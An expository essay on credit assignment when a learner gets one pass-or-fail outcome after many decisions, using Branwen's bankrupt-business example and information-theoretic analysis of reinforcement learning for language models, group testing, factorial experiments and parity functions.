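# Learning from a single pass-or-fail outcome after many decisions

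## A business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each decision contributed to an outcome, so that a learner can improve. It is easy when one decision leads to one visible result, but hard when a learner makes many decisions before getting a single result for all of them, as when a chess player loses after forty moves and cannot tell which move lost the game. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since the late 1950s, mostly in what is now reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs improve by trial and error. People who study organisations work on it too, because a company's results come from the choices of many people over many years.

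Gwern Branwen's online essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes an extreme case, a business that learns nothing about how it is doing except whether it goes bankrupt. Over several years, the people in it make millions or billions of decisions. They settle on a business model, rent a shop, place advertisements and pick one applicant out of scores, who then makes further decisions. At the end, the business has either turned a healthy profit or failed. If it failed, the feedback is the same whether the cause was a bad accountant, too little spending on research, a headquarters in the wrong city, a new regulation, a political crisis abroad or inefficiency throughout the business.

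Branwen uses the example to explain why markets survive alongside companies that plan so much internally. He argues that many systems learn on two levels. A fast method, such as a company's internal planning, does most of the learning but may be aimed at the wrong goal. A slow test that nobody can argue with, such as bankruptcy or death, eventually eliminates the systems that were aimed at the wrong goal. The imaginary business has only the slow test to learn from.

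In reinforcement learning, a *run* is one complete sequence of decisions that ends in an outcome, also called an episode, trajectory or rollout. The whole life of the business is one run. The *outcome bit* is the single pass-or-fail signal at the end of the run. A *policy* is the rule that produces a decision in each situation. In a computer, the policy is often a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. In the business, it is whatever shapes the staff's choices, such as written procedures, habits and the judgement of the person in charge. The *reward* is the number that the learner tries to increase, and with pass-or-fail feedback it is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the decisions in a run are a₁, a₂, … a_T, the learner sees one reward R after a_T. Credit assignment means estimating how much each a_t raised or lowered the chance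 that R would be 1.

### From checkers to the credit assignment problem

The problem goes back to early attempts to make computers learn board games. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Arthur Samuel (1959) described a program that could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote it. Checkers ends unambiguously, so in principle the program could have judged every move by how the game ended. Samuel wrote that if the program could look far enough ahead, one would need only to ask, "Is the machine still in the game?", much like judging a firm only by whether it has gone bankrupt.

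The program could not look that far, because a complete exploration of the game would involve something like 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. Instead, it looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it found there, mainly by the number of pieces on each side and then by positional advantages. Samuel's conditions for choosing a task were that it have a definite final goal and at least one intermediate goal that bears on it, and that the experimenter know whether more of the intermediate goal is good or bad. The program relied on the programmer for that knowledge. Samuel noted that if the programmer reversed the sign of the piece count, the program would learn to play better and better give-away checkers, in which the player tries to lose pieces.

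In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) called this difficulty the credit-assignment problem, a name still in use. He observed that playing chess and writing computer programs have a clear criterion of success, but that each success results from a vast number of internal decisions. If winning a game takes a million decisions, a machine could give each one a millionth of the credit, but Minsky thought this worked only where the decisions are nearly independent of one another, and that machines for which it worked were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

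Minsky also quoted Allen Newell, another founder of artificial intelligence research, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" for a whole game held enough information to permit any learning in the time available. Newell wanted the program to get feedback during each game on every subgoal it reached or missed. Minsky agreed. For complex problems, he wanted researchers to define success locally and to give the machine a graded series of problems, each solvable with what it had learned from the ones before. Without such a series, he thought, a machine would have to start with advanced abilities or explore on the scale of organic evolution. The business Branwen describes has neither local successes nor graded problems, and Branwen also turns to evolution.

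### Delayed, sparse, coarse and aggregated feedback

The firm's feedback is poor in several ways at once, and discussions of credit assignment often treat them as one. For example, the summary of *Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) names "temporal credit assignment with sparse rewards" as one core difficulty of the field. Four properties are worth distinguishing, because feedback can have any one without the others.

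Feedback is delayed when time passes between a decision and the signal about it. For example, a person turns the tap of an old shower and waits twenty seconds for the water to change. Apart from the delay, the feedback is excellent, because it follows every adjustment and the bather can feel exactly how hot the water is. The usual problem is that the bather turns the tap again before feeling the effect of the last turn.

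Feedback is sparse when most decisions produce no signal. In reinforcement learning, a sparse reward is zero at almost every step. If a cook sends out a hundred plates and hears from one diner, who says at once that the fish needed salt, that comment is prompt, detailed and about one dish, but the cook learns nothing from the other ninety-nine.

When someone tries several keys in a lock, the feedback is coarse, meaning it has few possible values, but it is immediate and specific to each key. The person learns whether each key turns the lock, but not whether a key that failed was nearly right.

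Feedback is aggregated when one score covers many decisions. A household electricity meter, for example, shows consumption continuously and to several digits, but only as a total. To find out how much electricity the old refrigerator uses, a person has to switch other things off.

Feedback from bankruptcy is delayed because it comes years after most of the decisions, sparse because it comes once, coarse because it has only two possible values, and aggregated because it covers everything that anyone in the firm did. Fixing some of these problems would leave others. If the owners learned the exact profit or loss on the last day, the feedback would no longer be coarse, but it would still be one late figure for billions of decisions. Monthly reports of only whether the firm was solvent would make the feedback much less sparse and less delayed, but each report would still be a yes or a no about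 the whole firm.

In the study of organisations, it matters whether early feedback is misleading or absent. Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004), in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, point out that earlier models of organisational learning mostly dealt with misleading feedback. Their example is the "beer game", a management exercise in which participants run a supply chain with several stages. Players get feedback along the way, but it can mislead them because stocks build up and run down with a delay while demand changes for outside reasons. Denrell and colleagues liken such settings to a T-maze, where an animal turns left or right and soon finds out whether there is food. Many tasks are more like a labyrinth, in which a turn leads only to another junction.

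Denrell and colleagues illustrate the labyrinth with an experiment by Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan, in which two players exchanged cards to bring one particular card to a target area. The rules forbade some exchanges, so the players sometimes had to move the card away from the target before they could get it there. Even after they had succeeded, it was seldom obvious which moves had been good. For their own model, Denrell and colleagues chose a task with a positive reward in one state and zero in every other, which they regarded as a demanding case for learning. It is still easier than Branwen's case, because their actors attempt the task repeatedly.

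### Which moment, and which part of the decision-maker

Aggregated feedback leaves two questions open. The first, temporal credit assignment, is which of the decisions along the way made the difference. Abram Demski, in the essay *The Credit Assignment Problem*, describes a learner that takes the critical action at time 12 and does not see the payoff until time 32. The second, structural credit assignment, is which part of the decision-maker produced the good or bad decisions, and so which part should change.

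Knowing which decision ruined the firm does not tell the owners who was at fault. Suppose they discover that the cause was a lease signed in the second year. The property team may have chosen badly, the sales department may have given that team a false forecast, or the chief executive may have overruled both. Similarly, if the owners knew only that the finance department was incompetent, they still would not know which of its thousands of decisions did the damage, and most of them may have been harmless.

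Minsky's article describes an early failure with structural credit. Friedberg built a system to write programs for a very simple simulated computer. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them and noted whether the program had done its task. It used that result to reinforce individual instructions, making those from successful programs more likely to appear again in the same positions. The system learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment. Credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that work together, and an instruction that is useful in one group may be worthless in another.

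John Holland's classifier systems, which he began to develop in the 1970s, addressed the same difficulty with an internal economy. In Demski's account, a classifier system consists of many small rules. A rule that produces a good output receives money and passes some of it back to the rules that activated it, which do the same in turn. Parasitic rules spoiled the scheme by activating useful rules and collecting money while contributing nothing. One group of researchers gave up on paying individual rules and instead judged whole sets of rules by their overall performance. Demski compares the first approach to a company that promotes good employees and dismisses bad ones, and the second to customers who choose between whole companies. If the only feedback is whether the company goes bankrupt, there is no way to identify the good employees, so only the second approach is possible.

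Large neural networks raise both questions at once. Branwen describes agents that DeepMind trained to play capture-the-flag in the video game Quake. If those agents had learned only from winning and losing, one bit per match (probably less, he adds) would have been the only basis for judging every action of every agent and for adjusting millions of parameters whose effects depend on one another.

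### The argument in numbered steps

Branwen presents the bankruptcy case in a few paragraphs of prose. It contains an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The outcome carries at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question.
2. The learner must share that bit among all the decisions in the run, and there may be billions of them.
3. Nobody can trace the firm's fate back through the decisions that led to it, and nobody can observe what would have happened if one of those decisions had gone differently.
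4. Therefore only brute comparison remains. Many firms act in different ways, and good decisions turn out, on average, to be more common among the survivors.

The first claim is about information, and mathematics can settle it. The second is about how a learner can use a signal, so it depends on which learning methods exist. The third is about what people can find out inside and outside an organisation.

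The third premise also combines two obstacles. Branwen writes that ideally one would trace every change in the company's finances to the decision behind it and the procedure that produced that decision, then compare the result with the alternative. The first obstacle is that no one has a record of who said what to whom. The second is that no one can see what would have happened if the firm had hired the other accountant. Recording every conversation would remove the first obstacle but not the second.

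Branwen concludes cautiously that there "would seem to be" no general approach except that of evolution, which he calls horrifically expensive and slow, and which works only under conditions such as reliable copying of whatever succeeded. This conclusion is limited to general approaches, because later in the same essay he describes methods that learn from far fewer runs by looking inside the decision-maker or by building a model of its surroundings. The bankrupt business is therefore the least informative case, in which a learner can see nothing between the policy and its result.

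He applies the same reasoning to the pay of chief executives. Their job is to make the decisions that no simple rule or production count covers, so an outsider cannot easily judge those decisions one by one. There may therefore be no better way to pay them than to tie their pay to the share price, even though this will sometimes reward them for events that clearly had nothing to do with them.

### What the case stipulates

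Real companies see accounts and sales figures long before they run out of money. As Demski notes, their managers can usually break a poor profit down into causes and can discount a bad year caused by the wider economy. The thought experiment excludes all of this information.

The thought experiment also doesn't specify what the staff knew when they started. An accountant, for example, would already know that customers should pay their invoices. The outcome bit is the only source of feedback, but for it to be the only source of knowledge too, the learner must begin with no idea which decisions tend to be good. Few people are ever in that position, but a neural network with random initial parameters is much closer to it.

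The imaginary case also simplifies by having a last day, when the firm has either succeeded or failed. An actual company that is solvent today may fail next year, so its survival is a provisional result. Demski points out more generally that the histories of evolution and the free market aren't divided into separate episodes, although most reinforcement learning methods assume such a division.

A bankrupt firm cannot use its outcome bit, because it no longer exists when the bit arrives. Only a learner that outlasts the firm can use it, such as a founder who starts again, an investor who holds shares in hundreds of companies, or an industry in which newcomers copy the survivors. A checkers program, by contrast, can lose a game, adjust its policy slightly, and start another a moment later, and it can repeat this many thousands of times.

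## How much information a pass-or-fail outcome carries

Branwen's first premise is that the outcome of a run gives the learner at most one bit. In a computer's memory, a bit is a 0 or a 1, so storing a pass-or-fail result always takes exactly one bit. In information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, bits measure how much a message reduces the receiver's uncertainty. By that measure, a result the learner could mostly predict carries less than one bit, and a result it was already sure of carries none.

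Learning that an event of probability q has happened conveys −log₂ q bits. A coin that lands heads conveys one bit, and an event with a chance of 1 in 1,024 conveys ten. Let p be the *pass rate*, the probability that a run under the current policy succeeds. A success then conveys −log₂ p bits and a failure −log₂(1 − p) bits. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is the entropy of the outcome:

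H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per run, H(p) | Runs per bit, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 6.6 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 88 |

A pass-or-fail outcome carries at most one bit of information on average, and it reaches that maximum only when the learner succeeds half the time. A single outcome can carry more. If a policy succeeds once in a thousand runs, a success carries about ten bits, but the learner typically goes through hundreds of failures first, and each of those carries almost no information. The chance of seeing no success in a batch of 1,000 such runs is 37%. If a policy nearly always succeeds, its failures are informative but rare.

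The outcome usually carries even less information about any particular decision. Suppose a firm survives 60% of the time with a good accountant and 40% of the time with a bad one, and the owners think theirs is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm then has a 50% chance of surviving, so learning whether it survived gives the owners one bit of information. But most of that bit is about luck and the firm's other decisions. If the firm survives, the owners are still only 60% sure that the accountant is good, and their uncertainty about the accountant has fallen from 1 bit to 0.971. The difference of 0.029 bits is the *mutual information* between the accountant's quality and the outcome. Branwen wrote that a match gives its players a single bit, and he was right to add "probably less".

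### Two counts for a billion decisions

How useful one bit is depends on what the learner is trying to find out. Suppose a firm made a billion yes-or-no decisions, only one of them caused it to fail, and reversing any of the others would have done no harm. If the owners could rerun the firm under identical conditions, they could reverse half the decisions and see whether it still failed. If it did, the fatal decision would be in the half they left alone. They could then split that half and repeat the test.

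Thirty tests are enough, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. No method can guarantee an answer in fewer, since 29 yes-or-no results can distinguish only about 537 million cases. Statisticians call this approach group testing. Robert Dorfman proposed it in 1943 to screen army recruits for syphilis by testing their blood samples in pools. The search is fast because each test has an even chance of either result, so it yields a full bit. If the owners instead reversed one decision at a time, each test would almost certainly end in another failure and yield about 0.00000003 bits. They would need half a billion tests on average.

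The number of tests rises slowly with the number of fatal decisions. If there were ten, each enough to sink the firm, the owners would need at least 278 tests. The other assumptions matter more. Thirty tests is the best case, because nobody can rerun a firm with half of its decisions reversed, luck affects the result, and reversing one decision often changes the effects of the others.

The second count is for a learner that has to find the right answer to every decision separately. A billion decisions with two options each have 2 to the power of a billion possible lists of answers. Identifying the right list takes a billion bits, and each run provides at most one bit, so the learner needs at least a billion runs. It could need far more if a run succeeds only when every answer is right, as with a password, because each failure then rules out only one list. With only 40 decisions, there would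 be about a trillion lists to try.

Learners rarely need to learn about each decision separately, because decisions that come from the same policy are related. A shop deciding whether to give credit to each of a million customers might use the rule "give credit to anyone who has paid on time for a year". If it is unsure only about the length of that period, and is considering 16 possibilities, four bits are enough to determine all million decisions. In general, picking one policy out of M candidates takes log₂ M bits, however many decisions each policy makes. It takes fewer if the learner already has reason to think some candidates are better than others.

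Branwen's phrase about one bit "split over billions of decisions" therefore exaggerates the difficulty when a policy with a short description makes the decisions. Such a policy can still be hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess. The learner needs a set of candidates that includes a good one, and runs whose outcomes distinguish the candidates.

### The comparison with next-word prediction

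Developers train language models on both pass-or-fail feedback and richer feedback, so the two can be compared directly. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an existing text and then receives the actual token. In a later stage, the model writes a long chain of reasoning to solve a task, and a program marks the answer right or wrong.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the information in each kind of training in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A model such as GPT-4 chooses among about 100,000 tokens, so naming one takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model can learn from each token of pretraining. The figure drops to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and Ord puts it at about 3 bits for most of training, when the model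 can also use the context.

Ord estimated the information per token in pass-or-fail training by dividing the outcome, which carries at most one bit, by the number of tokens in a run. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese company, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition in its first version and about 23,000 in a later one. A run of more than 10,000 tokens provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software and research tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guessed that a run would need about a million tokens, which would provide less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concluded that this newer kind of training provides between a thousand and a million times less information for the same amount of computing.

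Ord checked his figure of 3 bits per token against the size of GPT-4. He assumed that the model had about 10¹² parameters, which could store 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That comes to 3 bits per token, but only if every parameter is full, which weakens the check. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a research article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, cites experiments in which neural networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept only about 0.2 bits per token. That is still 2,000 times the maximum from a 10,000-token run with a pass-or-fail outcome, which is 0.0001 bits per token.

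Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less from either kind of training. Developers could also award partial credit. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. He adds that bits differ in value, since whether an attempt worked always matters to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely does.

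Ord's main figures count a full bit for each run, which requires a pass rate near 50%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considered other pass rates in a 2025 essay on the same question. An untrained model that has to produce one correct token out of 100,000 learns 16.6 bits if it sees the right token. If it guesses and is told only whether it was right, its pass rate is 1 in 100,000 and it learns 0.00018 bits on average, about 90,000 times less. Patel argued that a model spends most of its training at low pass rates, because each tenfold improvement takes roughly the same amount of computing. Some readers disputed that claim because the research on how models improve with scale measures their errors, not their pass rates. But *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply to both Ord and Patel, accepts Patel's main conclusion that pretraining has to bring the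 pass rate up to a reasonable level before pass-or-fail training can work.

Patel originally described the need to stumble on a right answer as a further handicap, on top of the low entropy. A reader pointed out that this counted the same problem twice, because H(p) is already low when right answers are rare. Patel then replaced the claim with a point about variance. At a low pass rate, one batch of runs may contain no successes and the next may contain one, so the adjustments to the model change sharply from batch to batch.

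Readers also objected to the formula for learning from the right answer. Patel used −log₂ p for this and compared it with H(p) for pass-or-fail feedback. Seeing the right answer must be at least as informative as a verdict, because it also shows whether the guess was correct. Patel's comparison implies the opposite at a pass rate of 0.9, giving 0.15 bits for the answer and 0.47 for the verdict, because it sets the surprise of one event against an average over two. Suppose that a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Seeing the right one conveys 1.5 bits on average. If the model guesses the likeliest and is told only whether it was right, it gets 1 bit, because a wrong guess doesn't reveal which of the other two was correct. With only two possible answers, the two kinds of feedback are equally informative.

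An unreviewed blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, supports this with a small experiment of 60 training runs in which learners had to memorise a number between 1 and N. Learners shown the number needed far fewer attempts than those told only whether they were right or wrong. Because the task isolates this effect so completely, the result gives little idea of how large the gap is in ordinary training.

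A complete correct solution can carry many bits, but only if someone else supplies it. If a model would produce a given solution once in a million attempts, a teacher who provides it conveys about 20 bits. A model searching alone needs about a million runs to find it, and each run's pass-or-fail outcome carries about 0.00002 bits, so the total is also about 20 bits.

### Bits per run and the size of the update

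Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines used the count of bits to make a prediction about LoRA, a method that leaves a large model's parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. They reasoned that if pass-or-fail training supplies very little information, the small set should be able to store everything the model learns.

In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems, attempting each one 32 times. At one bit per attempt, training could supply no more than 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The smallest version of LoRA, which added 3 million parameters, did as well as training the entire model. In larger experiments with harder problems, learning was also almost identical whether all of the parameters were trained or only a few. When the same team trained models to imitate written text, the smaller versions of LoRA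 fell behind once there was too much text for them to absorb.

These results fit the count but don't confirm it closely. At 2 bits per parameter, 3 million parameters could hold nearly 20 times the supposed maximum of 320,000 bits, so the model could have learned several bits per run and still had room. The true maximum may also be lower. If a problem has one right answer and the grader checks only the answer, 32 attempts can contain at most 32 different answers. Either one of those is right or none is, so there are 33 possibilities. That is about 5 bits per problem, or about 50,000 bits for 10,000 problems.

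Thinking Machines made the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained from a pretrained base model using outcome rewards alone. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts at each question, which makes 5.3 million runs. At one bit each, the outcomes would take up about two thirds of a megabyte.

Some researchers objected that a model receives much more than one bit from each run. The training used a *policy gradient*, a method that makes every decision in a successful run more likely and every decision in a failed run less likely. It does this by calculating a gradient, a list of numbers that specifies how to adjust each parameter. For a large model, the list has billions of entries and depends on every token in the run, so it seems odd to say that the update contains a single bit.

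The reply depends on what the information is about. For one run, the update is

G = (R − b) × g

where R is the reward, b is a *baseline* (the expected result, which the method subtracts), and g is the direction that would make the run's decisions more likely. The learner can calculate g before it knows the outcome, because g depends only on the run and the current policy. The outcome then determines whether to move along g or against it, and how far. It is as if someone had written two long sets of instructions, one to follow after a win and one to follow after a loss. However long the instructions are, the result only chooses between them.

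Thinking Machines put this into a short proof. Let F be the unknown rule that determines which runs earn a reward, and write A for R − b. Given everything the learner knew before the run,

I(G; F) ≤ I(g, A; F) = I(A; F | g) ≤ H(A)

where I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y. The first step holds because G is calculated from g and A, and no calculation can add information about F that its inputs lacked. The second holds because g by itself is unrelated to F. The last holds because A cannot convey more than its own entropy, which is at most one bit if A has two possible values. The size of the model doesn't appear anywhere. If the policy never succeeds, H(A) is zero and the model learns nothing.

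The gradient contains a lot of information, but nearly all of it is about the run and the policy, which the learner already had. The gradient's length still matters because it determines how one bit changes billions of parameters at once, and therefore how the model behaves on new problems. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that the outcome carries few bits but argues that they are enough because they bear directly on the task.

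### The outcome and everything else in the run

The proof assumes that the run itself contains no information about which runs earn rewards. This is reasonable for a mathematics problem, where the model writes every token of its solution and receives nothing from outside until the grade. It is less reasonable for a program that uses other software, reads error messages or deals with customers. If a test fails with a message that a file is missing, that message is evidence about what success requires, whether or not the run eventually succeeds.

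The one-bit limit therefore applies to the outcome, not to everything that happens during the run. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of research agents. These AI systems work on a task for 5 to 30 minutes and leave records of their tool use, reasoning and errors, but standard training reduces all of this to one number. Thinking Machines also describes one bit per run as a limit on policy gradients, and notes that a learner might extract much more information if it also trained itself to predict its observations. Branwen's example assumes that the firm cannot do this.

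### Measuring credit in bits

Mutual information also offers a way to define credit. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that sparse rewards are not what makes credit assignment hard. If every run has the same number of steps, adding one point to the reward at each step removes the sparsity but gives the learner no new information about which decisions are good. A reward for getting closer to the goal also removes the sparsity, and it does help.

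The difference is in what they call information sparsity. For a decision A made in a situation S, followed by a total reward Z, they measure I(A; Z | S), which is how much an observer who already knows the situation learns about the result from seeing the decision. The accountant's 0.029 bits is one such measurement. A task is information-sparse if this amount is close to zero even for the most informative of the policies the learner might start with. This happens when almost every run fails whatever the learner does.

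Arumugam and colleagues then propose several ways to measure the credit due to a single step. One holds every other step fixed and measures how much information the remaining step adds about the result. This works badly when the only reward comes at the end. If an observer already knows the firm's final state, finding out about a lease signed years earlier adds nothing, so every step except the last gets zero credit. Another holds only the earlier steps fixed and measures how much the next step adds to what an observer could already predict about the result. Added up over all the steps, these amounts equal the information that the whole run carries about its result. With a pass-or-fail outcome, even a billion decisions therefore carry at most one bit between them, although a few important ones may account for most of it.

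Dividing the bit is harder when decisions interact. Suppose two departments each choose one of two software systems at random, and the firm survives only if they choose the same one. Either choice alone says nothing about survival, but the two together determine it. If an observer learns the choices in order, the whole bit goes to whichever department chose second. Arumugam and Griffiths, in *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by separating the information that only one step provides (unique), the information that either of two steps would provide (redundant), and the information that appears only when an observer knows both (synergistic). They share it out with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings by averaging what each member adds to every possible group of the others. For a run of two steps, the first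 step's credit is

φ(1) = U₁ + ½(Rd + Sy)

where U₁ is its unique information, Rd the redundant information and Sy the synergistic information. Each department gets half a bit.

In principle, mutual information also handles long delays, because it does not depend on how recent a decision was. Arumugam and Griffiths describe a test problem in which a learner sees a weather forecast, decides whether to take an umbrella, makes a long series of decisions that don't matter, and finally gets wet or stays dry. Traditional methods give more credit to recent decisions, so they do worse as the series gets longer. Calculating each step's share exactly is hard, because it requires considering every possible group of steps, and a run of only 30 steps has more than a billion groups.

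Arumugam and Griffiths mean to use the shares to grade learning methods. They add up, over all runs, the gap between the credit under the learner's policy and the credit under the best possible policy. If the best policy for a pass-or-fail task always succeeds, its outcome has zero entropy, so every step gets zero credit. The same is true of a policy that always fails, so a learner that never succeeds would be graded as having made no errors. Information measures a decision's credit only when both the decision and the outcome vary between runs. If a firm pays its taxes in every run, an observer learns nothing about its survival from those payments, even if failing to pay would have closed it within a year.

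## When many outcomes reveal the effect of one decision

Branwen's second premise, that a learner must divide one bit among all the decisions in a run, is right for a single run. But with many runs, each outcome can be evidence about every decision at once.

Suppose 1,000 firms each toss a coin for every yes-or-no decision. To estimate how the choice of accountant affects survival, an observer sorts the firms into those that hired the expensive accountant and those that hired the cheap one, about 500 each, and compares how many in each group survived. To estimate the effect of the lease, the observer sorts the same firms again by lease. About half the firms in each lease group hired the expensive accountant, so the accountants' effect on the comparison cancels out, apart from chance. The observer can repeat this for every decision using the same 1,000 outcomes.

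Statisticians call this a factorial experiment. R. A. Fisher argued for it in agricultural research in the 1920s, when the usual advice was to vary one thing at a time. Researchers who follow that advice learn nothing about the accountant from the outcomes that test the lease. In a factorial experiment, they can use every outcome to judge both, and using it for one doesn't make it less useful for the other.

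### How many runs one comparison takes

The number of runs needed to detect an effect depends on its size. Let d be the true difference in pass rate between runs with one option and runs with the other, and let n be the number of runs in each group, or arm. If about half of all runs succeed, chance makes the observed difference vary around d with a standard deviation of √(0.5/n).

By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist (95% confidence) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). To meet both standards, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations, of which 1.96 are for the confidence and 0.84 for the power. Setting d = 2.8 × √(0.5/n) and solving for n gives

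n ≈ 3.92 / d²

| Change in pass rate | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 98 |
| 10 points | 392 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |

The accountant in the previous section raised a firm's chance of survival from 40% to 60%, so about 200 firms would be enough to detect the difference. If the accountant raised it by only one percentage point, detecting the difference would take 78,400 firms.

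Testing many decisions on the same outcomes produces false alarms. With a billion decisions and a 5% risk for each, chance could make 50 million irrelevant decisions look important. The observer can keep the risk of even one false alarm at 5% by requiring stronger evidence. The true difference then has to be about 7.4 standard deviations instead of 2.8, so testing a billion decisions takes only seven times as many runs as testing one, as long as the effects are the same size.

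A learner can improve with weaker evidence. It can adopt whichever option did better, because if the two are equally good, picking either one does no harm. If one option is better by one percentage point, it has an 84% chance of coming out ahead after 5,000 runs of each.

### Why many decisions still need many runs

When a large number of decisions matter, their effects cannot all be large. Write each decision as x₁, x₂, … x_N, where each x is +1 for one option and −1 for the other, and write the outcome as +1 for success and −1 for failure. If the learner makes every decision independently and chooses each option half the time, the effect dᵢ of a decision is the average of xᵢ multiplied by the outcome. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, prove a version of Parseval's identity, which implies that

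d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N² ≤ 1

When half of all runs succeed, each decision's squared effect is the share of the variation in outcomes that the decision accounts for. If the decisions are independent, these shares sum to at most 1, and to less when luck also affects the outcome. At any other pass rate p, the squared effects sum to at most 4p(1 − p), which is about 0.004 when one run in a thousand succeeds.

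If all N decisions have equal effects, each effect is at most 1/√N. The sample-size formula then gives at least 3.92N runs per arm. For a billion decisions, each effect is at most 0.003 percentage points, and the learner needs at least 7.8 billion runs in total. This is consistent with the minimum of a billion runs found by counting bits.

The second premise is therefore right that each run contributes little. One outcome gives about 0.72d² bits of information about a decision with a small effect d, so the accountant's effect of 0.2 gives 0.029 bits. But learning is limited by the number of decisions that matter, which may be far smaller than the number the firm made. If only 100 of the billion decisions affected survival, each could shift the chance of survival by up to 10 percentage points. About 5,500 firms would then be enough to find about 80 of the 100, even with the stricter standard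 for a billion tests.

Majority rule shows how this works when every decision counts. Suppose a firm makes 101 decisions and survives if it gets more of them right than wrong. Any one decision changes the result only if the other 100 split evenly, which happens with probability

C(100, 50) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08

where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose which 50 are right. Getting one decision right therefore raises the chance of survival by about 8 points, close to the limit of 10 points for 101 equal effects. Detecting it takes about 620 runs per arm. The same 1,240 runs test all 101 decisions, whereas separate experiments would take about 125,000. For larger numbers of decisions, O'Donnell and Tan give the approximation √(2/πN). With 10,001 decisions, each effect falls to 0.8 points and the number of runs rises to about 62,000 per arm, so a hundred times as many decisions need a hundred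 times as many runs.

Majority rule is a favourable case because the firm's decisions alone determine whether it survives. If instead each right decision adds the same amount to the chance of survival, each of 100 decisions can add at most one percentage point, because the total cannot exceed 100. Detecting a one-point effect takes 39,200 runs per arm, over 60 times as many as majority rule needs for about the same number of decisions. All 100 decisions together account for only 1% of the variation in outcomes, and luck accounts for the rest. Under this rule, the number of runs needed grows with the square of the number of decisions.

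### When no decision has an effect of its own

Luck is one reason for small effects. Another is *interaction*, a case in which the effect of one decision depends on which other decisions the learner made. For a majority of three, O'Donnell and Tan write the outcome as

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

Each term accounts for a quarter of the variation. The last term is an interaction among all three decisions, so examining the decisions one at a time will not reveal it.

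Under a rule called parity, decisions affect the outcome only through their interaction. Suppose that a firm makes 30 yes-or-no decisions and survives only if the number of "yes" decisions is even. Whichever way it makes one decision, the other 29 are equally likely to make the total odd or even, so its chance of survival is 50%. Every decision therefore has an average effect of zero, and comparing averages reveals nothing, however many firms there are. Comparing firms by their choices on two decisions, or even on 29, doesn't help either. The example in the previous section, in which two departments had to choose the same software, is parity with two decisions.

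In every run, reversing any one of the firm's 30 decisions would still have reversed the outcome, so after a bankruptcy the owners could truthfully blame each decision. O'Donnell and Tan use the term influence for the probability that reversing a decision changes the outcome. With 101 decisions under majority rule, each decision's influence and average effect are both 0.08, whereas under parity the influence is 1 and the average effect is 0.

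The effect disappears from the averages because the other 29 decisions vary at random. If the learner could hold them fixed and switch only the remaining one, the outcome would switch too. If each of the others takes its usual option 90% of the time, switching one decision changes the pass rate by about 0.15 percentage points, compared with 56 points if they do so 99% of the time. A learner that has almost settled on a policy can therefore detect interactions that it would miss if it chose at random, but only for policies close to its own.

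A learner could solve a parity if it already knew that survival depended on whether the number of "yes" answers among some unknown subset of the 30 decisions was even. Each outcome would give it one equation, and solving the equations from about 40 runs together would almost certainly be enough to identify the subset. The outcomes therefore contain enough information to find the rule, even though comparing averages doesn't reveal it. This method fails if chance reverses some of the outcomes, and nobody has found a fast method for that case.

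Neural networks can fail to learn parities for much the same reason. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) describes training a small network on lists of 0s and 1s to predict whether the number of 1s in a randomly chosen subset of positions was odd or even. The network was large enough to represent the rule exactly, but its accuracy fell as the lists grew longer, and at about 30 entries it did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training. The paper also proves that the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is correct, so following it hardly brings the network closer to the right one.

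*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) qualifies this result by showing that a network can learn parities in a feasible amount of time if it trains on small enough batches and starts from carefully constructed parameters. Constructing these parameters does not require knowing which parity the network has to learn.

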